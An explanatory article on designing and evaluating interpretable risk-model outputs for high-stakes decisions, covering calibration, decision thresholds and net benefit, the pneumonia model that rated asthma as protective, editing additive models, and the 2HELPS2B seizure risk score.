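# Designing and Checking Interpretable Outputs of AI Systems in High-Stakes Decisions

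## What a decision-maker needs from a model's output

Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices use statistical models to estimate how likely it is that a patient has a disease, a defendant will be arrested again, a borrower will default, or a benefit claim contains an error. The model's output may be a probability, a score, a category such as "high risk", a recommendation, a reason, or several of these. A doctor, judge or official then decides what to do. Researchers who work on interpretable outputs study whether the decision-maker can understand the output, believe it to the right degree, and decide better with it than without it. The work comes from medical statistics, decision theory, machine learning and experimental psychology. Its vocabulary can be confusing because it often has two names for the same quantity and sometimes uses a word in two senses.

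An invented screening programme can illustrate most of what a decision-maker needs from a model's output. A health service screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, so the base rate (the share of positive cases) is 10 percent. A model estimates each person's probability of disease from their age, a blood marker and a few symptoms. To keep the arithmetic short, the model in this example gives only four different probabilities.

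| Stated probability | People | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |

### Prediction, threshold, action

The probability is a prediction. The health service also needs an action, here a biopsy, and a threshold, the probability at or above which it takes that action. If the threshold is 10 percent, a person at 20 percent has a biopsy even though she is probably healthy, and this is reasonable. Similarly, Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

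A change in the action can change the risk threshold for taking it without changing the prediction. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1 percent of its users an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10 percent, because a tenth of 10 percent equals the 1 percent risk of the side effect. If the drug lowered the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the threshold would drop to 5 percent.

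With the threshold at 10 percent, the screening model flags 200 people. Sorting everyone by flag and by true state gives the confusion matrix.

| | With the disease | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 true positives | 125 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged | 25 false negatives | 775 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, 75 of 100, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags, 125 of 900, or about 14 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, about 86 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, 75 of 200, or 37.5 percent. In machine learning, sensitivity is called recall and positive predictive value is called precision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical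 decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity is calculated among people known to be sick, but nobody knows whether a patient is sick when the decision must be made. The positive predictive value is calculated among flagged people, and the doctor can see whether her patient was flagged. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model classifies 850 of the 1,000 people correctly and a rule that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly.

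The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. Suppose the health service moves the model to a population in which only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, and the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. The model then flags about 8 sick people and 138 healthy ones, so a flagged person has a 5 percent chance of having the disease. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, gives the example of a rapid coronavirus test with 80 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity. A person who tested positive had a 2.0 percent chance of being infected when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus, and an 81.6 percent chance when 1,000 in 10,000 did.

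*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) retells that example and reports a study in which 30 physicians and 56 students answered eight such problems. Between 65 and 93 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample was small, and the study probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because on half the problems an answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculated figure up to rounding. Still, a system that shows only a sensitivity, or only a flag, leaves the user to do a calculation that most people get wrong.

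Expressing probabilities as counts of people makes them easier to interpret. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* defines natural frequencies as "frequency counts that preserve base rates", the form used in the tables above. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomized crossover trial with medical and psychology students, in which 36.2 percent of answers were right with natural frequencies and 21.6 percent with odds and likelihood ratios, a more technical format. Nearly two thirds of answers were wrong even with natural frequencies, which is a reason to print the predictive value itself.

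### Ranking people and stating probabilities

A model can be good at two separate things. The first is discrimination, which here means how well the model ranks sick people above healthy ones, not unfair treatment. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The screening model has an AUC of 0.86, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

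A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of the people given a 20 percent chance of having the disease, about 20 percent turn out to have it. The screening model is perfectly calibrated because the table was built that way (30 of the 150 people at 20 percent have the disease, 45 of the 50 at 90 percent, and so on).

Suppose a second model, applied to the same 1,000 people, gives 9 percent to each of the 100 sick people and 1 percent to each of the 900 healthy ones. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Everyone at 9 percent has the disease, and the probabilities add up to 18 expected cases when there are 100. With the threshold at 10 percent, the model flags nobody and misses all 100. Conversely, a model that gives everyone 10 percent is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, so it is useless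 for choosing whom to biopsy.

An analyst who has the outcomes can easily repair the second model by relabelling its two values. This process, called recalibration, keeps people in the same order, so it cannot fix a model that ranks them badly.

Poor calibration can greatly change how many people a model selects for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two heart disease risk models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overstated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 percent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

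A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, is the standard way to show calibration. An analyst groups people with similar stated probabilities and plots one point per group, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of cases on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If someone divided all the screening model's probabilities by ten, the top group's point would move to 9 percent on the horizontal axis, while 90 percent of the group would still have the disease. The point would then be far above the diagonal, which means the model understates risk. A point below the diagonal means the model overstates risk.

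Real models give almost everyone a different probability, so the analyst has to choose the groups or fit a smooth curve, and the result depends somewhat on that choice. Among 50 people given a 90 percent probability, chance could easily produce 43 or 47 cases instead of the expected 45. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve.

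A model that is well calibrated overall can also be badly calibrated for some groups. Suppose the 150 people given a 20 percent risk are 75 men, 25 of whom have the disease, and 75 women, 5 of whom do. Their combined point lies exactly on the diagonal, but the true rate is 33 percent for the men and 7 percent for the women. Separate diagrams for men and women would show the difference. Nobody can run this check for every combination of characteristics, and in practice no model can be calibrated for all of them.

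The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a sick person and 0 for a healthy one, so lower scores are better. At a stated probability of 90 percent, the squared gap is 0.01 for a sick person and 0.81 for a healthy one. The screening model scores 0.053, and giving everyone the base rate scores 0.09. Dividing all the model's probabilities by ten leaves its AUC at 0.86 but raises its Brier score to 0.091, slightly worse than giving everyone the base rate. The perfect ranker with the wrong probabilities scores 0.083.

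The Brier score is proper, which means that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the true ones. Its values depend on the base rate, so they are useful mainly for comparing models on the same people. It also does not account for how much harm a mistake does.

### From costs to a threshold

So far the 10 percent threshold has been an assumption. It follows from a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that a person has the disease, C_FP the cost of a biopsy on a healthy person, and C_FN the cost of missing a sick one. Neither has to be in money, and each counts only the loss compared with the right decision for that person. A biopsy is a mistake only if the person is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone is a mistake only if she is sick, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when

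(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. In practice, people often start from the number of false alarms they would accept. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has chosen a threshold of 10 percent, even if she never compared the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm.

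The rule compares p with a ratio of costs, so it gives the right answer only if p is a real probability. This is why calibration matters for decisions and why the perfect ranker failed.

How to weigh false positives against false negatives is a value judgement, and reasonable people differ over it. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. When its researchers asked clinicians from several countries for reasonable thresholds for advanced surgery, the answers ranged from 5 to 40 percent. A surgeon who uses a 5 percent threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, compared with up to three for every two at 40 percent. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common practice of choosing the threshold by a statistical criterion, such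 as maximizing the sum of sensitivity and specificity. That criterion treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

Once there is a threshold t, net benefit measures what the model is worth at that threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of people. The factor t/(1 − t) weights each false positive relative to a true positive, and it is 1/9 when t is 10 percent. The screening model's net benefit is 75/1,000 − (125/1,000) × 1/9, or 0.061, which is equivalent to finding 61 sick people per 1,000 with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9, or zero, and giving nobody a biopsy also has a net benefit of zero, so the model is clearly worth using.

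Because people disagree about the threshold t, analysts usually calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. At a threshold of 5 percent, the screening model's net benefit is 0.068, compared with 0.053 for giving everyone a biopsy. If all the model's probabilities were ten times too low, it would flag only the top group and its net benefit would be 0.045. A health service would then do better to biopsy everyone than to use the model, but it could not detect this from the AUC, which would be unchanged.

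In a real example, ADNEX at a 10 percent risk threshold produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, a net benefit of 0.44. Nearly half of these women had a malignant tumour, so advanced surgery for all of them would have a net benefit of 0.43 by the same formula. The model improves on that by only about 0.01, less than its AUC of 0.91 would suggest.

### Following the output, and when not to

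Doctors do not biopsy exactly the patients a model flags, although net benefit is calculated as if they did. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on these errors and finds that researchers count them in different ways.

A doctor may think a patient is healthy, see no flag from the model, and send home someone who has the disease. Ten of the experiments used a measure that counts this as over-reliance, because both the advice and the decision were wrong. Another ten used a measure that excludes the case, because the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. This second measure covers only cases where the user's first judgement differed from the advice. It tracks how often users who began wrong switched to correct advice,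 and how often users who began right rejected incorrect advice. It seems the better measure of the advice's effect, though the experimenter must record the user's judgement before the advice appears. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, so they are weak evidence about doctors and judges.

Both approaches suit yes-or-no advice better than probabilities. Of the 150 people at 20 percent risk, 120 are healthy. A doctor who biopsies all 150 follows a "wrong" flag 120 times, but her decisions are right because missing a case does much more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. Whether she relied too much on the model depends on whether she knew anything that would have justified a different decision.

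### A model that people can follow, and an explanation added later

A decision-maker may want to see how a model produced its output. Suppose a screening model adds three points for a raised blood marker, two for age over 60, and one for each of two symptoms, and a printed table converts the total into a probability. A doctor can do this by hand. The model is interpretable, meaning a person can follow its own calculation from inputs to output.

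A neural network might produce the same four values by a calculation too complex for anyone to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) counts both this kind of model and a simple model whose owner keeps it secret as black boxes. She also holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and comes in degrees. Even a simple sum is too long for a doctor to follow at the bedside if it has 300 terms.

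After an opaque model has run, an analyst can use a second method to construct a post-hoc explanation of its output. The explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually determined the output. Suppose the model uses age, but the analyst fits a simple rule to its outputs that uses retirement instead. Most retired people are old, so the rule might reproduce 95 percent of the outputs, yet it would give the wrong reason every time. A high rate of agreement with the model therefore does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead, though this depends a good deal on whether an equally accurate one is available.

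An interpretable model can be wrong about the disease. Its explanation accurately describes how it calculated its output, but the reasons in that explanation may be false. A doctor who can see those reasons has some chance of noticing a mistake.

A global account of a model also differs from a reason for one case. The full list of points is a global account because it covers how the model treats everybody. "Three points for the blood marker, two for age" is the reason for one patient's result. Anyone who has the list can work out the reason for a patient's sum. For the network, an analyst has to produce the global account and the reason separately, and a correct global statement ("the blood marker matters most") may not apply to a patient whose probability came mainly from her age.

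What an output should include depends on who needs it. A decision-maker, such as a doctor seeing a patient, needs the probability, the threshold, and some idea of what the model leaves out, since she may know something that it doesn't use. The person affected needs the reason for the output in her own case, stated so that she could spot an error in her record, such as a wrong age. An auditor, such as a regulator or a hospital statistician, needs an explanation of how the model behaves overall, together with outputs and outcomes for many people, because miscalibration can't be detected from a single case.

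Anyone judging such a system, in medicine or elsewhere, can ask four questions about it. A good answer to one guarantees little about the others. For example, a doctor may easily follow how the points add up, even in a hospital where the system's probabilities are no longer accurate.

1. Can the user follow the output?
2. Do its probabilities hold?
3. Are its reasons faithful?
4. Do decisions improve?

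## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. Neural networks ranked the patients best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a single weight. The project team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

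Their reason came from another system they had trained, which produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This pattern was in the data because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A model trained on these records is accurate for asthmatic patients who get intensive care, but it dangerously underestimates the risk to those whom a hospital sends home because the model rated them as low-risk.

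Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount this history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and it knew ways to repair them. It worried more about faults that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective, and no one would notice. Logistic regression had the same asthma fault, but the team could see it in a single weight and change that weight.

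Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets with a type of model they hoped would be both accurate and readable. The dataset described 14,199 patients, 10.86 percent of whom died, using 46 features such as age, temperature and blood tests. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and a training set of 195,901 patients.

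| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models did about as well as the best opaque ones. The ranking of the top models in the pneumonia column may be partly due to chance, since the test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths.

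### A sum of curves

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

log-odds = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 percent probability of death, and log-odds of −2.2 mean about 10 percent. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The constant b0 is the starting value, and each curve f_j converts a patient's value on feature j into an amount to add to it or subtract from it. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

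Each term f_ij models a joint effect of two features that separate curves for each cannot reproduce. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest, so no single age curve fits both groups. The full model had 46 curves and 10 of these pair terms.

This example uses an invented patient aged 86 with asthma, a temperature of 41.6°C and rapid breathing. The first four values below are close to published values from Caruana's group and later users of the same data. The last two are made up, and every other term is assumed to be zero.

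| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value b0 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Asthma | −0.20 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| Breathing rate | +0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.70 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.70), or 33 percent. The table is the model's whole calculation for this patient, so the explanation is faithful by construction. A doctor can see that the fever matters most and that asthma lowered the estimate.

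The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read as a whole, but a reader can still see which terms contributed most to one patient's prediction. For one patient with a predicted risk of about 93 percent, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7.

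### How the software learns a curve

The usual software today is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as open-source code. It builds the curves in very small steps:

1. Start every patient at the base rate, with all curves flat at zero.
2. Take one feature, say age. For each patient, calculate the gap between the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) and the current probability. Fit a small decision tree to these gaps using age alone. The tree divides the ages into a few ranges and gives each range a correction.
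3. Multiply the corrections by a small number such as 0.01 and add them to the age curve.
4. Recalculate the gaps and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and continue for thousands of rounds.
5. Look for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining gaps, and add the most useful ones.

Every tree in the age curve uses only age, so the sum of thousands of them is still a function of age that fits on one graph. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, a single tree can split on several features, so one graph can't show the whole effect of age. The software cycles through the features in small steps, which makes their order unimportant and divides the effect among related features. If it finished the age curve before starting on the number of other diseases, it would attribute the effects of both to age. The software also repeats the training on resampled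 data and averages the results, and the spread between repetitions gives each curve rough error bars.

Medical researchers now use the method fairly routinely. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, uses it as the main model, with steps of 0.01, up to 5,000 rounds and ten pairs, and compares it with an opaque model and a logistic regression. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* applies it to Aboriginal perinatal mental health care, where some clinicians hesitate to use predictions they cannot follow. *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis* leaves out the pairs to keep the model readable. Outside medicine, Amsterdam used the same type of model to screen welfare applications. However, *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based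 mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, describes these models as giving up accuracy for explainability.

### Reading and editing

A clinician reads a curve by comparing it with what she knows. In the 2015 pneumonia model, the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Most of this is unsurprising. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, and an apparent drop above 100 that Caruana and colleagues attribute to the small number of patients that old. The heart-rate curve looked so strange that the researchers went back to the records, where they found that 91 percent of patients had a heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured", and that nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120.

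If a curve looks wrong, the clinician can change it without retraining the model. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets users select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise or delete it. Deleting the asthma term changes its contribution from −0.2 to 0, which raises the invented patient's risk from 33 to 38 percent. The same edit would raise another asthmatic patient's risk from 9 to 10.8 percent, so a hospital that admits people at 10 percent would now admit that patient.

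Edits like this hardly affect overall accuracy. When Wang, Kale and colleagues removed the drop in risk above age 100 in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), accuracy on a sample of 5,000 training patients fell by 0.0004, because the model now wrongly classified two survivors as deaths. The edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of an edit, since a harmful edit that affected few people would barely change it.

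The effect on calibration is harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues centre each curve so that its average contribution is zero, and they infer that deleting a curve does not bias the predictions. This holds exactly for log-odds but only approximately for probabilities. For example, if a curve adds one to the log-odds for half the patients and subtracts one for the other half, a starting probability of 10 percent becomes an average of 13.6 percent. The discrepancy hardly matters for a term as small as asthma.

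Calibration among the asthmatic patients matters more. Deleting the term raises their predicted odds of death by 22 percent. If the model matched their recorded death rate before the edit, it now overstates it, and a calibration plot for this group would show the repair as an error. But the recorded deaths are the wrong standard, because they occurred under intensive care. The hospital needs to know the risk for asthmatic patients it sends home, and it can't get that from the records. Setting the term to zero is a cautious guess, and Wang and colleagues accept that the right value may be positive. Their tool reports accuracy, AUC and the confusion matrix but not calibration, so a user would not see the change in calibration.

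The same team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 26,564 patients. A physician removed a peak in risk at 96°F because there is no physiological reason for 96 to be worse than 95. He also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which may have arisen because doctors waited to see whether drugs would lower the fever. He raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressures, many of which were probably measurement errors, because he considered a false alarm safer than a missed case.

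That last edit seems questionable. The threshold should already reflect how harmful misses are relative to false alarms, so an editor who also raises the curve accounts for the same harm twice.

Editors also disagree about which patterns to remove from a model. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that scored applicants with almost no debt worse than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, because such applicants may have little experience with credit. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another kept it, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

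Researchers have recently tried to make editing more systematic. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), on ground movement in earthquakes, corrects the curves only for features whose physics is well understood. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate model first and then having experts prune or extend it, even if this lowers accuracy. In the user study in *Editable XAI* (2026), which was not specifically about additive models, accuracy on the original data was 78.9 percent when people could only read the explanations, 59.8 percent when they edited them freely and 69.9 percent when they edited with AI help. The edits were meant to make the system follow written guidelines that differed from the data, so some loss was to be expected. Still, the 19-point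 drop with free editing suggests that the pneumonia edits barely reduced accuracy because they affected so few patients.

### What a curve does not settle

When features are correlated, the data do not determine a unique set of curves. Suppose two features always have the same value. Anyone can then add an arbitrary function h to the first curve and subtract it from the second, and every prediction stays the same:

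(f_1 + h) + (f_2 − h) = f_1 + f_2

Many real features overlap, though few match perfectly. One patient in the readmission study had been an inpatient 40 times in total, including 19 times in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. These counts contributed 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21, respectively. The total contribution is meaningful, but its division among the four counts probably isn't, and retraining the model might change it. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (2023) reports that redundant features can also produce false pair terms or let one feature dominate all the pair terms.

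Correlation also complicates repairs. If an analyst deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease could absorb much of the asthma effect, and the error would remain in those curves. Zeroing the asthma curve after training at least leaves the other curves unchanged.

Readers can also easily mistake the association a curve shows for a causal effect. The asthma term correctly described an association in the records, but it would have been wrong to conclude that asthma protects people. The jump in risk at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, or it might be noise. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* treats sudden jumps in such curves as possible signs of the cut-offs at which doctors change treatment, so an editor who smooths every jump would erase that evidence.

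Finally, someone has to recognize the fault, and a reader who knew nothing about medicine would have no reason to question a small negative number next to "asthma". Experts can also misread a curve. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes using an explainable boosting machine to find storm-cloud peaks in satellite images. The researchers noticed a suspicious spike at low brightness and first blamed shadows, but a closer look at the images showed them that this explanation was wrong.

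### Whether people catch the errors they can see

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, repeat a common claim about transparent models, that "understandable models have understandable flaws." The pneumonia case partly supports this claim. Wang's group found the drop in risk above age 100 in two opaque models trained on the same data, where it was much harder to notice. Caruana and colleagues also found two patterns that the 1990s project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered predicted risk. They suspected that early or intensive treatment was again the reason. But they already knew about asthma when they examined the model, and nobody counted the faults they overlooked. The case therefore shows that experts can find errors by inspecting a transparent model, but not how often they do.

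*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the claim on users in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features and either showed or hid its coefficients. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for the ten ordinary test apartments, so only the presentation differed.

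People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were clearly better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs (p = 0.5), although doing so would have helped them because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

The experiment tested error detection with a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups in how far people departed from the model's price.

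The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price if they saw no warning (p < 0.001 for both unusual apartments), but had no significant effect on those who saw it (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

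The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and doctors looking at familiar risk factors might do better. The experiments also tested a different task from the one in the pneumonia case. Participants had to judge one apartment after another, whereas Caruana's group had time to study the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had that time too, and they point out that they designed the misleading apartments by reading the coefficients, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. A doctor treating a patient is closer to the participants' position. The experiments support having her record her own estimate first and having the system flag unusual cases, but they give little reason to expect that showing her the model's terms will be enough.

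## A seizure score that can be added up at the bedside

Nobody can add up the pneumonia model's 46 curves in their head, so a doctor needs a computer to use it. A scoring system replaces the curves with a few small whole numbers and a table that converts their total into a risk. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) trace such scores back to a parole model of 1928. They observe that people still build many of them ad hoc, either by having a panel of experts choose the points or by rounding the weights of a regression. Their method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number points directly. Neurologists working with them used it to build 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients.

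### How long to record a patient's brain waves

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Critically ill patients often have seizures without visible convulsions. In the University of Wisconsin's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*, the neurologist Aaron Struck says that more than 75 percent of the time, doctors can't detect these seizures by watching the patient. Hospitals therefore leave the electrodes on for hours or days. This continuous EEG ties up machines, technicians and the specialists who read the recordings, so someone has to decide how long each patient should stay on it.

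The benefit to patients is less clear. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss randomized trial of 364 patients that compared 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG with two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizure activity, but mortality at six months was similar. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a score that helps a hospital find more seizures per hour of recording may not help it save more patients.

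### Six items and a total

In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues built 2HELPS2B from 5,427 EEG recordings made at three American hospitals. Certified readers had coded the recordings in a standard vocabulary. The researchers considered 24 variables, including diagnoses and many kinds of brain-wave pattern, and chose a score with six items.

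| Item | What the reader looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency above 2 Hz | A repeating pattern that recurs more than twice a second | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | Isolated spikes or sharp waves at irregular intervals | 1 |
| Lateralized or bilateral independent patterns | Sharp waves that recur regularly on one side of the brain, or on both sides with separate timing, or slow waves that repeat on one side | 1 |
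| "Plus" features | Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Prior seizure | A history of epilepsy, or a recent event that looked like a seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges (BIRDs) | Short runs of rhythmic activity that resemble a seizure but stop too soon to count as one | 2 |

The name is a mnemonic for the items: 2 Hz, Epileptiform, Lateralized, Plus, Seizure, and 2 points for BIRDs. Two of the items can apply only to patients who have a repeating pattern. A patient whose one-sided sharp waves repeat 2.5 times a second, with fast activity on top, gets three points for what looks like one abnormality on the screen.

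The definitions have narrowed slightly since 2017. The original paper counted the frequency of slow waves that repeat over the whole head, but the later validation study excluded these waves because their frequency is unrelated to seizure risk. The validation study also gave the point for plus features only when they occurred on one of the patterns in the third row. A hospital that wants the validated risks should use the later definitions.

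The total runs from 0 to 7, and one formula converts it into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − 3)))

The log-odds start at −3 and each point adds 1. For scores of 0 to 5, the formula gives 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1 and 88.1 percent. Rounded to whole numbers, these are the risks on the published card.

Suppose a patient has a bleed on the left side of her brain. Her right arm twitched rhythmically yesterday, which counts as a suspected seizure (one point). The first hour of EEG shows sharp waves that recur once a second over the left side (one point) and some isolated spikes (one point). Her total is 3, so her estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^0), or 50 percent. If the person reading the EEG had overlooked the spikes, the estimate would be 27 percent. If nobody had written down the twitching either, it would be 12 percent.

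### How the algorithm finds the points

RiskSLIM chooses the points that minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i s_i)) + C0 × (number of items)

where s_i is the total for patient i, including the constant (−3 in this score), and y_i is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. Every coefficient must be a whole number within a range that the user sets.

The first part is the logistic loss. For each patient, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A patient who has a seizure adds 0.13 to the sum if her predicted risk was 88 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent, and 3.05 if it was 5 percent. Like the Brier score, this loss is proper, so minimizing it favours calibration. The second part is a penalty on length, and C0 is the largest increase in loss the user would accept to drop an item.

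The team also required 2HELPS2B to have at most six items and coefficients between −10 and 10. Users can add other rules, such as a maximum number of age cut-offs or a minimum predicted risk for a certain kind of patient.

Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression can distort its risk estimates, though it seems an easier way to get whole numbers. In an invented example, a regression has a constant of −3 and five items, each with a weight of 0.6. A patient with all five has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 50 percent. Rounding each weight to 1 raises her log-odds to 2 and her risk to 88 percent, but the AUC does not change. If each weight were 0.4, rounding would reduce them all to zero and give every patient the same 5 percent risk. Rounding treats each weight separately, whereas the best whole-number solution may raise one weight to make up for lowering another.

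On the seizure data, Struck and colleagues found that a penalized logistic regression under the same limits ranked patients as well as RiskSLIM did, with an AUC of 0.821 against 0.819, but had a calibration error of 8.9 percent against 2.7. The comparison probably favors RiskSLIM slightly, because the researchers chose the regression's settings to maximize its AUC, and settings chosen for calibration might have narrowed the gap. Without any limits, the regression reached an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0 percent, but it used 21 variables with fractional weights and was too complex to add up by hand.

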